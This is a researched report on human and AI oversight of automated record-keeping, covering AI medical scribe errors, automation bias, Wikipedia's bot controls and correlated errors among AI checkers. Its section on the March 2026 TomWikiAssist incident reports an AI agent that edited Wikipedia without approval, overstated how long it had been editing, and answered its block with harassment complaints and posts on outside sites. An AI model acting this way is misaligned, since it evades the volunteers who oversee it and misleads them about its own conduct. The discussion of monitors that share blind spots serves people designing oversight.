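About two thirds of the drafts received a perfect score, while 19 (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another gave the wrong dose of a drug, and a third left out a scan the doctor had discussed.

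If the same share of all 7,545 drafts contained a serious error, about 400 drafts would have had one. But the 356 assessed drafts were not a random sample. The doctors had volunteered to try the tool, and the hospital asked each to assess 10 drafts on each of two days. The median doctor assessed 11 in total, and nobody knows whether the skipped drafts were better or worse. On busy days, the drafts may have contained more errors and the doctors may have assessed fewer of them.

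Each doctor also judged drafts of their own consultations, so the study counts only the errors they noticed. If they noticed half of the serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would be about twice as high. The form they filled in asked about each type of error, which may have made them read more carefully than usual. The study therefore shows a good deal about the kinds of error in the drafts, but very little about how many remained after the doctors signed them.

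The editing data do not show whether doctors catch errors, either. In figures from the tool's vendor for 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (15%) unedited. Many drafts needed no correction, so an unedited note is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that a draft was wrong. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, yet gave all 26 drafts they assessed a perfect score. They may have been rewriting for style. To find out whether its doctors catch errors, a hospital has to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations.

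### How much protection a signature gives

Hospitals often treat the doctor's signature as the safeguard against such errors. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, call this safeguard fragile. They argue that the signature makes doctors responsible for the note without giving them the time or information needed to check it. Doctors often review the draft after the consultation, perhaps after several similar ones, and then have to rely on memory. Because most drafts are good enough, doctors may read them less and less closely. Hospitals also buy these tools to save time, so careful checking can look like a failure to use them properly.

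*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed discussions on clinicians' Reddit forums, where contributors linked problems with AI-drafted notes to time pressure and their own checking habits. These are unverified accounts from people who chose to post.

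Reviewers are particularly weak at catching omissions. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that a note does not show what is missing from it. If a patient mentioned shortness of breath and the draft leaves it out, every sentence the doctor reads may still be true. Omissions were the most common error in the Davis pilot, even though a doctor can report one only after remembering what is missing.

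The best reply to this argument is that review has removed many errors in the past. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the text from each stage with the original recording.

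| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 |

*For the record* credits human review with the whole drop from 63.6% to 7.8%. Most of the drop came from the transcriptionists, who removed about 91% of the significant errors. The doctors then removed about half of the rest. Their review was useful, and the errors left for them were presumably the harder ones, but it fell far short of guaranteeing that errors would be caught.

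The old software also made mistakes that were easier to spot. It wrote "cereal" for "serial", and in one note it turned an instruction to follow up in three to five days into a remark about neck veins. A language model is more likely to write a fluent sentence that is false. One error that both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed was the loss of the words "as needed" from a prescription for the painkiller oxycodone, so the signed note called for a dose every four hours.

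In a more recent and less encouraging experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. The patients were invented, so these doctors, unlike those at Davis, could not rely on their memory of a patient to notice a mistake.

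Preston and colleagues accept that review can work when the reviewer has enough time, knows the context and has good information. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a hospital can rely on review to catch errors without providing those conditions, and on present evidence it can't.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Psychologists studied similar failures long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

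In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had an automatic aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for students without an aid. An accountant with a good alert system is in a similar position, because an entry without an alert starts to look as if somebody has checked it.

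Later research has found the same tendency in experts. Preston and colleagues cite studies in which wrong output from automated systems worsened clinicians' diagnoses and readings of medical images. They add that research across industries suggests training or accountability alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only one screen in a hundred did. After many screens without a tool, they gave up each search sooner.

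Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses. In their experiment, the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that some rare targets remain hard to find even when people can make corrections. The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 known cancers to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

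Checking a ledger differs from the tasks in these studies, because the accountant only has to realise that the laptop entry is in the wrong account, not find it on a crowded screen. The effect of rarity may therefore be smaller or larger. But it is a reason to doubt any recognition rate from a test with many errors, including the 39% in the coding experiment. Rarity is also not the only problem, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues contained an error.

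### Why a more accurate agent can be harder to oversee

As an agent improves, it makes fewer errors and its overseers have more reason to trust it. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI system closely at first, then leaving it to work once it seemed to be doing well. The remaining errors may also be less obvious. In the test by Laban and colleagues, for example, the strongest models altered a document's content instead of deleting it. Overseers who rarely see errors also have fewer chances to learn what they look like.

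Suppose a firm replaces its bookkeeping agent with a better one, and a reviewer spends two minutes reading each of the 4,000 entries it makes a month. The recognition rates in this example are invented.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 200 | 20 |
| Share the reviewer recognises | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong entries found | 120 | 6 |
| Wrong entries left | 80 | 14 |
| Hours of reading per error found | 1.1 | 22 |

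Oversight has become worse in this example, since the reviewer is now more likely to miss each error, but the ledger still has fewer wrong entries. Even if the reviewer missed all the new agent's errors, 20 wrong entries would remain instead of 80. In general, if the reviewer used to miss a share *m* of the errors, the number left in the ledger cannot rise as long as the new agent makes at most *m* times as many errors as the old one.

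The danger is that the firm may then let the new agent change suppliers' bank details without approval because the reviewer hardly ever finds anything wrong. The reviewer found errors in 3% of the old agent's entries and 0.15% of the new agent's, a twentyfold fall, but the real error rate fell only tenfold. A firm that relies on its reviewer's findings will therefore overestimate the improvement. If the remaining errors are also more expensive, losses could grow even as the number of errors falls.

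### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One proposal is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the agent's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking people recruited online to make decisions about healthy meals. Some decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective designs least.

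An accountant reviewing a ledger would look at the invoice and choose an account before the software shows the agent's choice. This takes nearly as long as doing the bookkeeping by hand, so it makes sense only for a sample of entries or for the riskiest ones. A doctor reviewing a patient's note could enter the dose separately and let the software compare it with the draft. Preston and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors write the clinically important judgements themselves and leave the rest to the tool. Neither arrangement is supported by evidence like that from the meal experiment, but both would give the reviewer something independent to compare with the agent's version.

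Explicit acceptance criteria, which list in writing what must be true for an entry to be correct, look less promising on their own. The checklist in the third browser study saved time but didn't help reviewers catch more errors. Participants in the coding experiment had all the requirements in writing and still missed most of the silent errors. They did better when they turned a requirement into a specific test with a known answer, like the charge and the equal refund. A firm's checklist should therefore use items such as "if the item is a laptop, the account is equipment" instead of "account is correct", so that the reviewer can see at once whether the entry passes. The reviewer should also be the one to tick the items, because ticks based on the agent's description of its work repeat its mistakes.

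Feedback may help more. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They resolved 51% of the silent errors in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They still made extra checks in roughly nine cases out of ten, but they targeted them better and were more likely to understand what they found. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Reviewers of real records seldom learn what they missed, unless the firm tells them about errors that surface later or uses planted errors, which a later section covers.

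A warning has a shorter effect, if any. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reminder at the start of the day to read carefully will wear off before it is needed.

The case for smaller batches rests mostly on the approval study described earlier, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasted. That decline is a reason to try shorter sessions, but it doesn't show that a break restores attention. Errors would also be just as rare in smaller batches. If 0.5% of entries are wrong, about 78% of 50-entry batches will contain no errors.

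Even less direct evidence supports rotating reviewers. Rotation could bring in someone who knows a rule that the usual reviewer doesn't, but it also takes work away from the person who knows the background. Another accountant can read the laptop invoice just as well, but a doctor who wasn't at the consultation can't tell from the note alone that the dose was 5 milligrams.

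## Many people watching one record: bots and AI agents on Wikipedia

When only one person reviews changes to a record, nobody catches what that person misses. On Wikipedia, thousands of volunteers can check one another's changes and those made by programs called bots, which have edited the site since 2002. Most bots follow fixed rules and have little in common with a modern AI agent, but volunteers oversee them in public, so outsiders can study how well the oversight works. In March 2026 the volunteers also had to deal with an AI agent.

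### From approval to blocking

Under the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, oversight begins before a bot starts regular editing. Its operator applies on a public page for approval of each task. The Bot Approvals Group, a team of volunteers with programming experience, usually allows a short trial first, and the operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes. Approval covers only the task described. For example, an operator whose bot is approved to archive one group's discussions should apply again before using it to archive another's.

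A trial is informative because a fixed program that handles 50 pages correctly will probably treat the next 5,000 the same way. To keep this true, the policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, since a misspelling may be part of a quotation. Almost everything a language model writes depends on context, so a trial without errors would be much weaker evidence of how an AI agent will edit later, especially if the agent chooses its own topics.

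Each bot needs its own account, normally with a name ending in "Bot". Its user page must identify the operator, who has to repair any damage the bot causes. If another user directs the bot to make an edit, the bot must identify that user. A firm needs the same information to spot a trainee using a bookkeeping agent's permissions.

An approved bot also receives a "bot" flag, which makes the software hide its edits by default from the public list of recent changes, where thousands of routine edits would otherwise make human edits hard to find. As a result, a bot that starts to malfunction after approval gets less attention than a newcomer would. This is partly offset by the policy that operators should run most bots slowly enough for people to review the edits, normally at no more than 20 edits a minute.

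Wikipedia's software stores every version of a page, along with the account that made the change, the time and a short summary. Anyone can open this history and compare two versions side by side. Registered editors can also add pages to a watchlist, which shows them the latest changes to those pages. For example, an editor with 40 articles about bridges on a watchlist will see a changed date in any of them without searching for it.

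Nobody is watching a new page yet, so a separate group of volunteers patrols new pages. The patrollers can fall behind. In May 2023 they held a drive to review a backlog of redirects, pages that only forward the reader to another page. They completed 23,851 reviews and cleared the backlog, but it was soon rising again, according to their June newsletter, preserved on Wikipedia's *User talk:AssumeGoodWraith*.

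A stricter method is to hold an edit until an experienced editor accepts it. The German Wikipedia does this on all articles, using software called Flagged Revisions. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged the English edition to adopt it in January 2009, after vandals edited the pages of two living American senators to say they had died. English editors tried a version in 2010, dropped it in 2011 and agreed in 2012 to bring it back, but by 2021 they were not using it widely, even for biographies of living people. On most English pages, readers therefore see an edit before anyone has checked it.

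Edits are correspondingly easy to reverse. Any editor can restore an earlier version of a page, and trusted editors can use a rollback button to undo an account's latest run of edits to a page with one click. The rejected text stays in the page's history, so others can check whether the reversal was right. If the account keeps making such edits, an administrator can block it, and can block an unapproved bot without discussing it first. Many approved bots also have a stop button on their user page.

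### How ClueBot NG scores an edit

ClueBot NG has been reversing vandalism on the English Wikipedia since 2010. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* explains that the bot learns from a collection of edits that volunteers have labelled as vandalism or constructive. The program counts how often each word and two-word phrase appears in the two groups. Words common in vandalism raise an edit's score, and words rare in vandalism lower it. A neural network then combines these results with other statistics about the edit to produce a final score from 0 to 1.

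The bot reverses an edit that scores above the threshold unless a filter prevents it. It does not reverse edits by users on a list of trusted accounts, or by users with enough edits and few warnings. It also reverses the same person on the same page no more than once a day, except on specially listed pages. On other pages, someone whose good edit is reversed can therefore make it again that day, and the bot will leave it in place.

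The operators set a limit on the share of good edits that the bot may reverse by mistake. A program then finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that limit, using edits that at least two people have reviewed and that were not used in training. The bot catches about 55% of vandalism with a limit of 0.25%, and about 40% with the stricter limit of 0.1% that the operators were using in 2024. Earlier bots, which relied on simple rules and lists of forbidden words, caught only 5% to 10%.

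The table applies both limits to 100,000 edits, on the assumption that a tenth of them are vandalism.

| Limit on good edits reversed | Vandalism reversed | Vandalism missed | Good edits reversed | Share of reversals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5,500 | 4,500 | 225 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 90 | 2.2% |

The stricter limit spares 135 good edits and lets through 1,500 more acts of vandalism, or about 11 for each good edit spared. (The filters reduce the number of wrongful reversals below these figures, and slightly reduce the catch as well.)

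Editors argued over this trade-off during the bot's trial, in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). One of them, Stepheng3, calculated that at the 0.25% limit one reversal in 28 was wrong, so the bot would undo about 90 good edits a day. Most of the people affected had made fewer than ten edits, and Stepheng3 thought that newcomers who saw a machine undo their work within seconds were unlikely to return. The bot's main programmer replied that without it, volunteers would spend their time removing vandalism instead of writing articles, and any vandalism they missed would stay on the site.

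Later research supports the concern about newcomers. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) identifies the automated tools used to reject contributions as one cause of Wikipedia's declining ability to keep new editors. It also cites the site's wider quality control system and rules that had become hard to change, so the decline can't be attributed to ClueBot NG alone.

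During the trial, the programmer raised the threshold until the bot reversed none of the 963 good edits in the test set, and estimated that the false-positive rate was now about 0.1%. The programmer had already acknowledged that confirming such a low rate would take a larger test set. By the sampling formula used earlier for the ledger, zero errors in 963 edits rules out only rates above roughly 0.3%.

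User complaints would have been an even worse guide. One person whose edit the bot had wrongly reversed found the reporting procedure so daunting that they ignored it. The bot also once restored vandalism that a human had removed in the same second. People have to oversee a program's repairs to a record too, because repairs are also edits.

### What happened when the bot stopped

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went offline four times, for periods of days to weeks. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages to study how much Wikipedia depended on the bot. The average reversal took almost twice as long while it was down. Volunteers and other tools also reversed a smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but they eventually got to the remaining ones.

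The outages were not a randomized experiment, so other conditions may have differed too. Still, four separate interruptions are fairly good evidence that the bot made the difference. They also suggest that Wikipedia's layers of oversight overlap, since losing one mostly caused delays. An insult left in a footballer's article for an extra hour does little harm, but the same delay in correcting a delivery address matters more. Vandalism is also usually obvious to anyone who sees it, so the study gives little reason to expect that someone would eventually notice a plausible but wrong date.

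### Do bots fight one another?

When many programs write to one record, one may keep undoing another's work. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes, Floridi and Yasseri studied this in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), which covered Wikipedia's first ten years. They treated one bot reverting another's edit as a strong sign of conflict, and found many such reverts. According to *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, by the research group GroupLens, the four researchers concluded that Wikipedia lacked control over its bots, and news reports of raging bot wars followed.

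Later that year, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) replied in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Their first example was Addbot, a program that cleared out links Wikipedia articles no longer needed. In March 2013, it removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, which looked like the worst case of conflict between bots. The contributions were links between the different language versions of an article, and Wikipedia had begun to keep those links in a central database, Wikidata.

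Geiger and Halfaker combined the counts with a close reading of what the bots were doing, and concluded that the great majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. Their account is more convincing because a count of reversals can't distinguish a dispute from an update, though it doesn't show that bots never get in each other's way. A firm that counts how often its agents overwrite one another will have the same problem. If one agent enters an estimated electricity bill and another replaces it with the actual amount, the count will include a reversal even though both agents did their job.

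### TomWikiAssist, March 2026

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several new ones, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to a blog post by the agent quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The fullest account of what followed is *TomWikiAssist*, from the newsletter The Wikipedian.

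Volunteers patrolling new pages recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. An editor called SecretSpectre noticed it first, according to the news site ForkLog. When asked, the agent said it was an AI built on Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. It then added a notice to its user page accepting responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator known on the site as Chaotic Enby, blocked the agent as an unapproved bot.

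According to the dates in The Wikipedian, the agent had gone unnoticed for less than a week. But in a blog post of 12 March, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks". The newsletter's dates are more credible because its author went through the discussions on the site, while a model's account of its own past may be invented.

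The patrollers had identified the kind of author but had not necessarily found a mistake. The Wikipedian calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that might have survived a casual review, and judges that the agent caused far more drama than damage. Patrollers caught the agent through the pages it created, which go to them automatically. Catching its changes to existing articles depended on whoever happened to be watching those articles.

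A few days after the block, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page, where a blocked account can usually still post, what it had been meant to do. The agent answered at length and named a person as its operator. Editors also tried to halt the agent using a specially chosen text string, with mixed results. The agent then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment and calling questions about its operator a personal attack. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. An administrator removed its access to the talk page, and further posts appeared on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

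These posts don't show what an agent does when left entirely to itself. Gizmodo reports that the operator, an executive at a financial technology firm, told 404 Media he had set the agent to work because Wikipedia lacked important material, and that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. But according to the agent's blog, it chose the articles and made the changes without anyone's approval.

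On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. According to The Wikipedian, the only detailed source on this account, HermeneuticMind made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which hide the origin of traffic by routing it through ordinary home connections. The account went quiet without complaining, and an administrator blocked it. It remains unclear whether an agent ran the account or a person was pasting text from a chatbot.

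### The rule of March 2026

When TomWikiAssist was blocked, Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline, dated 24 November 2025 and quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), did not cover changes to existing articles, so the agent's other edits broke the older bot policy instead.

A broader rule followed on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided it adds no content, and to help translate articles from other language editions. The page is marked as a guideline, which editors should generally follow but which allows exceptions, although several news reports call it a policy.

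Maiberg reports a vote of 40 to 2 in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. This is consistent with Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, which reports more than 40 participants. The guideline's page gives no tally. Wikipedia editors settle such questions by discussion and consensus, so the exact count matters less than it would in an election.

*AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told 404 Media that editors had long been divided but that cautious optimism was turning into worry. The rule makes AI-generated text easier to remove once somebody has identified it, but does less to help anyone identify it. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, and requires more evidence than style before editors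 impose sanctions. This protects innocent editors, but its style gave TomWikiAssist away, and without its quick admission the patrollers would have had a harder case to make.

### Why many watchers help, and where they run out

Public oversight works on Wikipedia largely because reversing an edit takes less effort than making one. A vandal might spend a minute writing an insult that a reviewer can remove with one click. The page history shows exactly what changed, and the reviewer often knows the subject and cares about the page.

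Having more watchers also makes it more likely that someone will check an edit properly. Suppose, for illustration, that each person watching a page has a 5% chance of properly checking a given edit. With 100 watchers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. With 10 watchers it is about 40%, and with 2 it is about 10%. This calculation assumes that the watchers act independently. If each leaves the checking to the others, or if none knows the subject, 100 watchers may be no more likely than 2 to check the edit properly.

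An article on a minor chemical compound may have no active watchers. If an agent adds a false boiling point there, anyone who knows the correct one is unlikely to see the edit. ClueBot NG looks for vandalism, and a well-written sentence containing a wrong number does not resemble it. Other sites and programs can copy the number before anyone corrects it.

Wikipedia's controls on bots also rely on speed or volume to reveal that a program is editing. The bot policy treats fast, error-prone mass editing as a problem whether a program or a person does it, but an agent that makes six edits a day looks like any other volunteer. According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist edited at roughly a human's pace and volume. In a discussion about AI agents that began in mid-February, one editor bet that any participant could build an agent that would edit undetected. The known cases can't show whether that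 editor was right, because they include only agents that somebody caught, and the two caught in March were neither sophisticated nor careful.

If the operator stays hidden, the bot policy's main remedy also fails, because volunteers have to stop the program and repair its damage themselves. Blocking an account doesn't prevent the same operator from opening another. Even when TomWikiAssist named its operator, editors could not tell at the time whether the name was right, and Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing users' identities made the question awkward to discuss.

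Volunteers' time is the scarcest resource. To check a new article properly, a person has to open its sources and compare them with the text, while an agent can produce the next article in minutes. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". An editor quoted in 404 Media's report on the new rule said colleagues were overwhelmed by cases involving language models.

Since August 2025, Wikipedia editors have been able to send obviously AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. In December 2025 the site introduced a filter for possible AI-generated text. On 24 September 2026 the English edition switched on a tool that warns users when they paste text containing hidden traces from a major chatbot. This tool will catch careless people more often than agents, since an agent that submits text directly to Wikipedia's servers doesn't paste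 anything.

### What a company ledger lacks

A firm can copy much of Wikipedia's oversight system, but it has far fewer people to run it. Perhaps three employees can open the bookkeeping firm's ledger, and only the accountant has reason to read the office supplies account. Some entries record salaries, which most staff aren't allowed to see. Letting everyone correct entries would also break the maker-checker rule and make fraud easier.

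The evidence behind a ledger entry is also less accessible. A Wikipedia article is supposed to cite published sources, so a stranger can often check it. A reader needs the invoice and the firm's own rule on equipment to see that the laptop is in the wrong account. Mistakes can also be harder to undo than on Wikipedia, where an editor can repair a page by restoring an old version, because reversing a ledger entry does not bring back money that has left the bank.

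In other ways the firm is better off. It issues its agents' logins, so it knows who runs each one and can cut off access permanently. It can also compare its books with a bank statement, and no equivalent document exists for an encyclopedia article.

A firm can come closest to Wikipedia's watchlists by notifying the people who have an interest in a particular entry. If the online shop emails customers whenever its support agent changes a delivery address, a customer who never asked for a change will probably object before the parcel leaves. The warning should go to the old contact details as well as the new ones. A supplier can check its bank details in the same way. Neither the customer nor the supplier would notice a laptop wrongly recorded under office supplies, because the mistake does not affect them.

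## AI agents checking one another

A firm with three employees can use a second AI agent to check every entry its bookkeeping agent makes. If the bookkeeping agent makes 4,000 entries a month, the firm's accountant would need 133 hours to read them at two minutes each, while a checking agent could read them overnight. The main difficulty is that the checking agent may make the same mistakes as the bookkeeping agent.

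### Three arrangements and the person's part in each

In the simplest arrangement, one agent prepares an entry and another validates it, which applies the maker-checker rule to software. If the validator agrees, the software posts the entry; otherwise, an accountant decides. The accountant also writes the rules that both agents follow, but never sees an entry that both get wrong in the same way.

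A firm can also have several agents vote. Each of five agents chooses an account for the laptop, and the software posts the majority's choice if the majority is large enough. The accountant sets that threshold and settles the closer votes. For example, the software might post the entry after a vote of 5–0 or 4–1 and send every other result to the accountant.

A monitoring agent reads the audit trail after the bookkeeping agent has posted its entries, and alerts the accountant when something looks wrong. Unlike Wikipedia's ClueBot NG, it doesn't change anything itself. The accountant investigates, stops the bookkeeping agent if necessary and arranges the correction. This arrangement leaves the accountant with the most work, and a payment may already have left the bank before the accountant can act.

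### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose two checking agents each miss 10% of wrong entries. If their misses are independent, each agent misses 10% of the entries that the other missed, so 1% of wrong entries, or 10 in 1,000, get past both.

Misses are independent only if an entry that fools one agent is no more likely than any other to fool the other agent. That is doubtful for a laptop on an invoice headed "office goods". The correlation *ρ* measures the overlap, from 0 for independent misses to 1 when both agents always miss the same entries. If each agent misses a share *p* of the errors, the share that both miss is

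*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, so 55 of the 1,000 wrong entries get through. One agent alone would miss 100, so the second agent still helps, but it catches only 45 of those 100 instead of 90.

Adding a second checking agent also adds false alarms. Suppose each agent wrongly flags 2% of the month's 3,980 correct entries, and a flag from either agent sends the entry to the accountant. One agent produces about 80 false alarms. Two agents produce about 158 if their false alarms are independent, or about 119 if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5.

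### How far language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When two models both got a question wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

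These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the correlation in the formula above. They matter when a validator chooses an account itself and then compares it with the bookkeeping agent's choice. If the validator also errs on half of the entries that the bookkeeping agent gets wrong, and the two pick the same wrong account in 60% of those cases, 30% of the bookkeeping agent's errors pass as agreed. When they pick different wrong accounts, the accountant sees the entry because the agents disagree.

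Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Buying from another vendor therefore does not guarantee different mistakes.

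The researchers also had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If a firm saves money by using a weak model to check a strong one, the bookkeeping agent may have been right in many of the disputes that reach the accountant.

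Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers note that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish that it causes the favouritism.

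In 2026, three studies estimated how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. A formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish converts *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel on 1,000 items, *SynthAVE* (2026) had models validate product data for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges' preferences between pairs of answers.

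| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | About 0.2 (implied by the formula) | 3.5 |

At a correlation of 0.36, any number of judges would be equivalent to at most 2.8 independent ones (1/0.36). In the nine-judge study, all the judges were wrong on 51 items, but if they had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. A firm that posts every unanimous decision without human review could post such errors.

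Using different models helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In the two-checker example, that drop in correlation would lower the joint miss rate from 5.8% to 4.1%. The whole panel also did better than any single judge. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors. None of these studies tested ledger entries, so a firm would have to measure how often its checkers miss the same errors in its own ledger.

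### What hospitals found when two people checked

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check the same dose. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), by Westbrook and colleagues, is a study of nine wards of a children's hospital, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

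The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What happened | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) |

In a primed check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that in an independent check, the checking nurse works from the original order and looks at the colleague's check only afterwards.

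Double-checking had no significant association with fewer errors where the hospital required it. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 means no difference, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.21. That range includes a useful benefit, and 36 independent checks are far too few to judge whether independent checking works. Where the hospital left the choice to nurses, they double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have taken more care over checks they chose to make, but the doses may also have differed in other ways. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

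*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* is based on observation of children's units. It calls primed checks done to get two signatures "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff for independent checks, and some saw no point in repeating them when they already knew the drug and the patient.

Even a check that covers the right step can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error together and not recognised the mistake.

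An AI validator makes a primed check if it receives the bookkeeping agent's choice of account and the reason for it. For an independent check, the validator should receive only the invoice and the firm's rules, and choose an account itself. Ordinary software should then compare the two choices. An independent check takes a nurse several minutes that the ward may not have, but an AI validator needs only some extra computing. Agents could therefore routinely make independent checks, which nurses in the study almost never made.

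### Do models report or shield one another?

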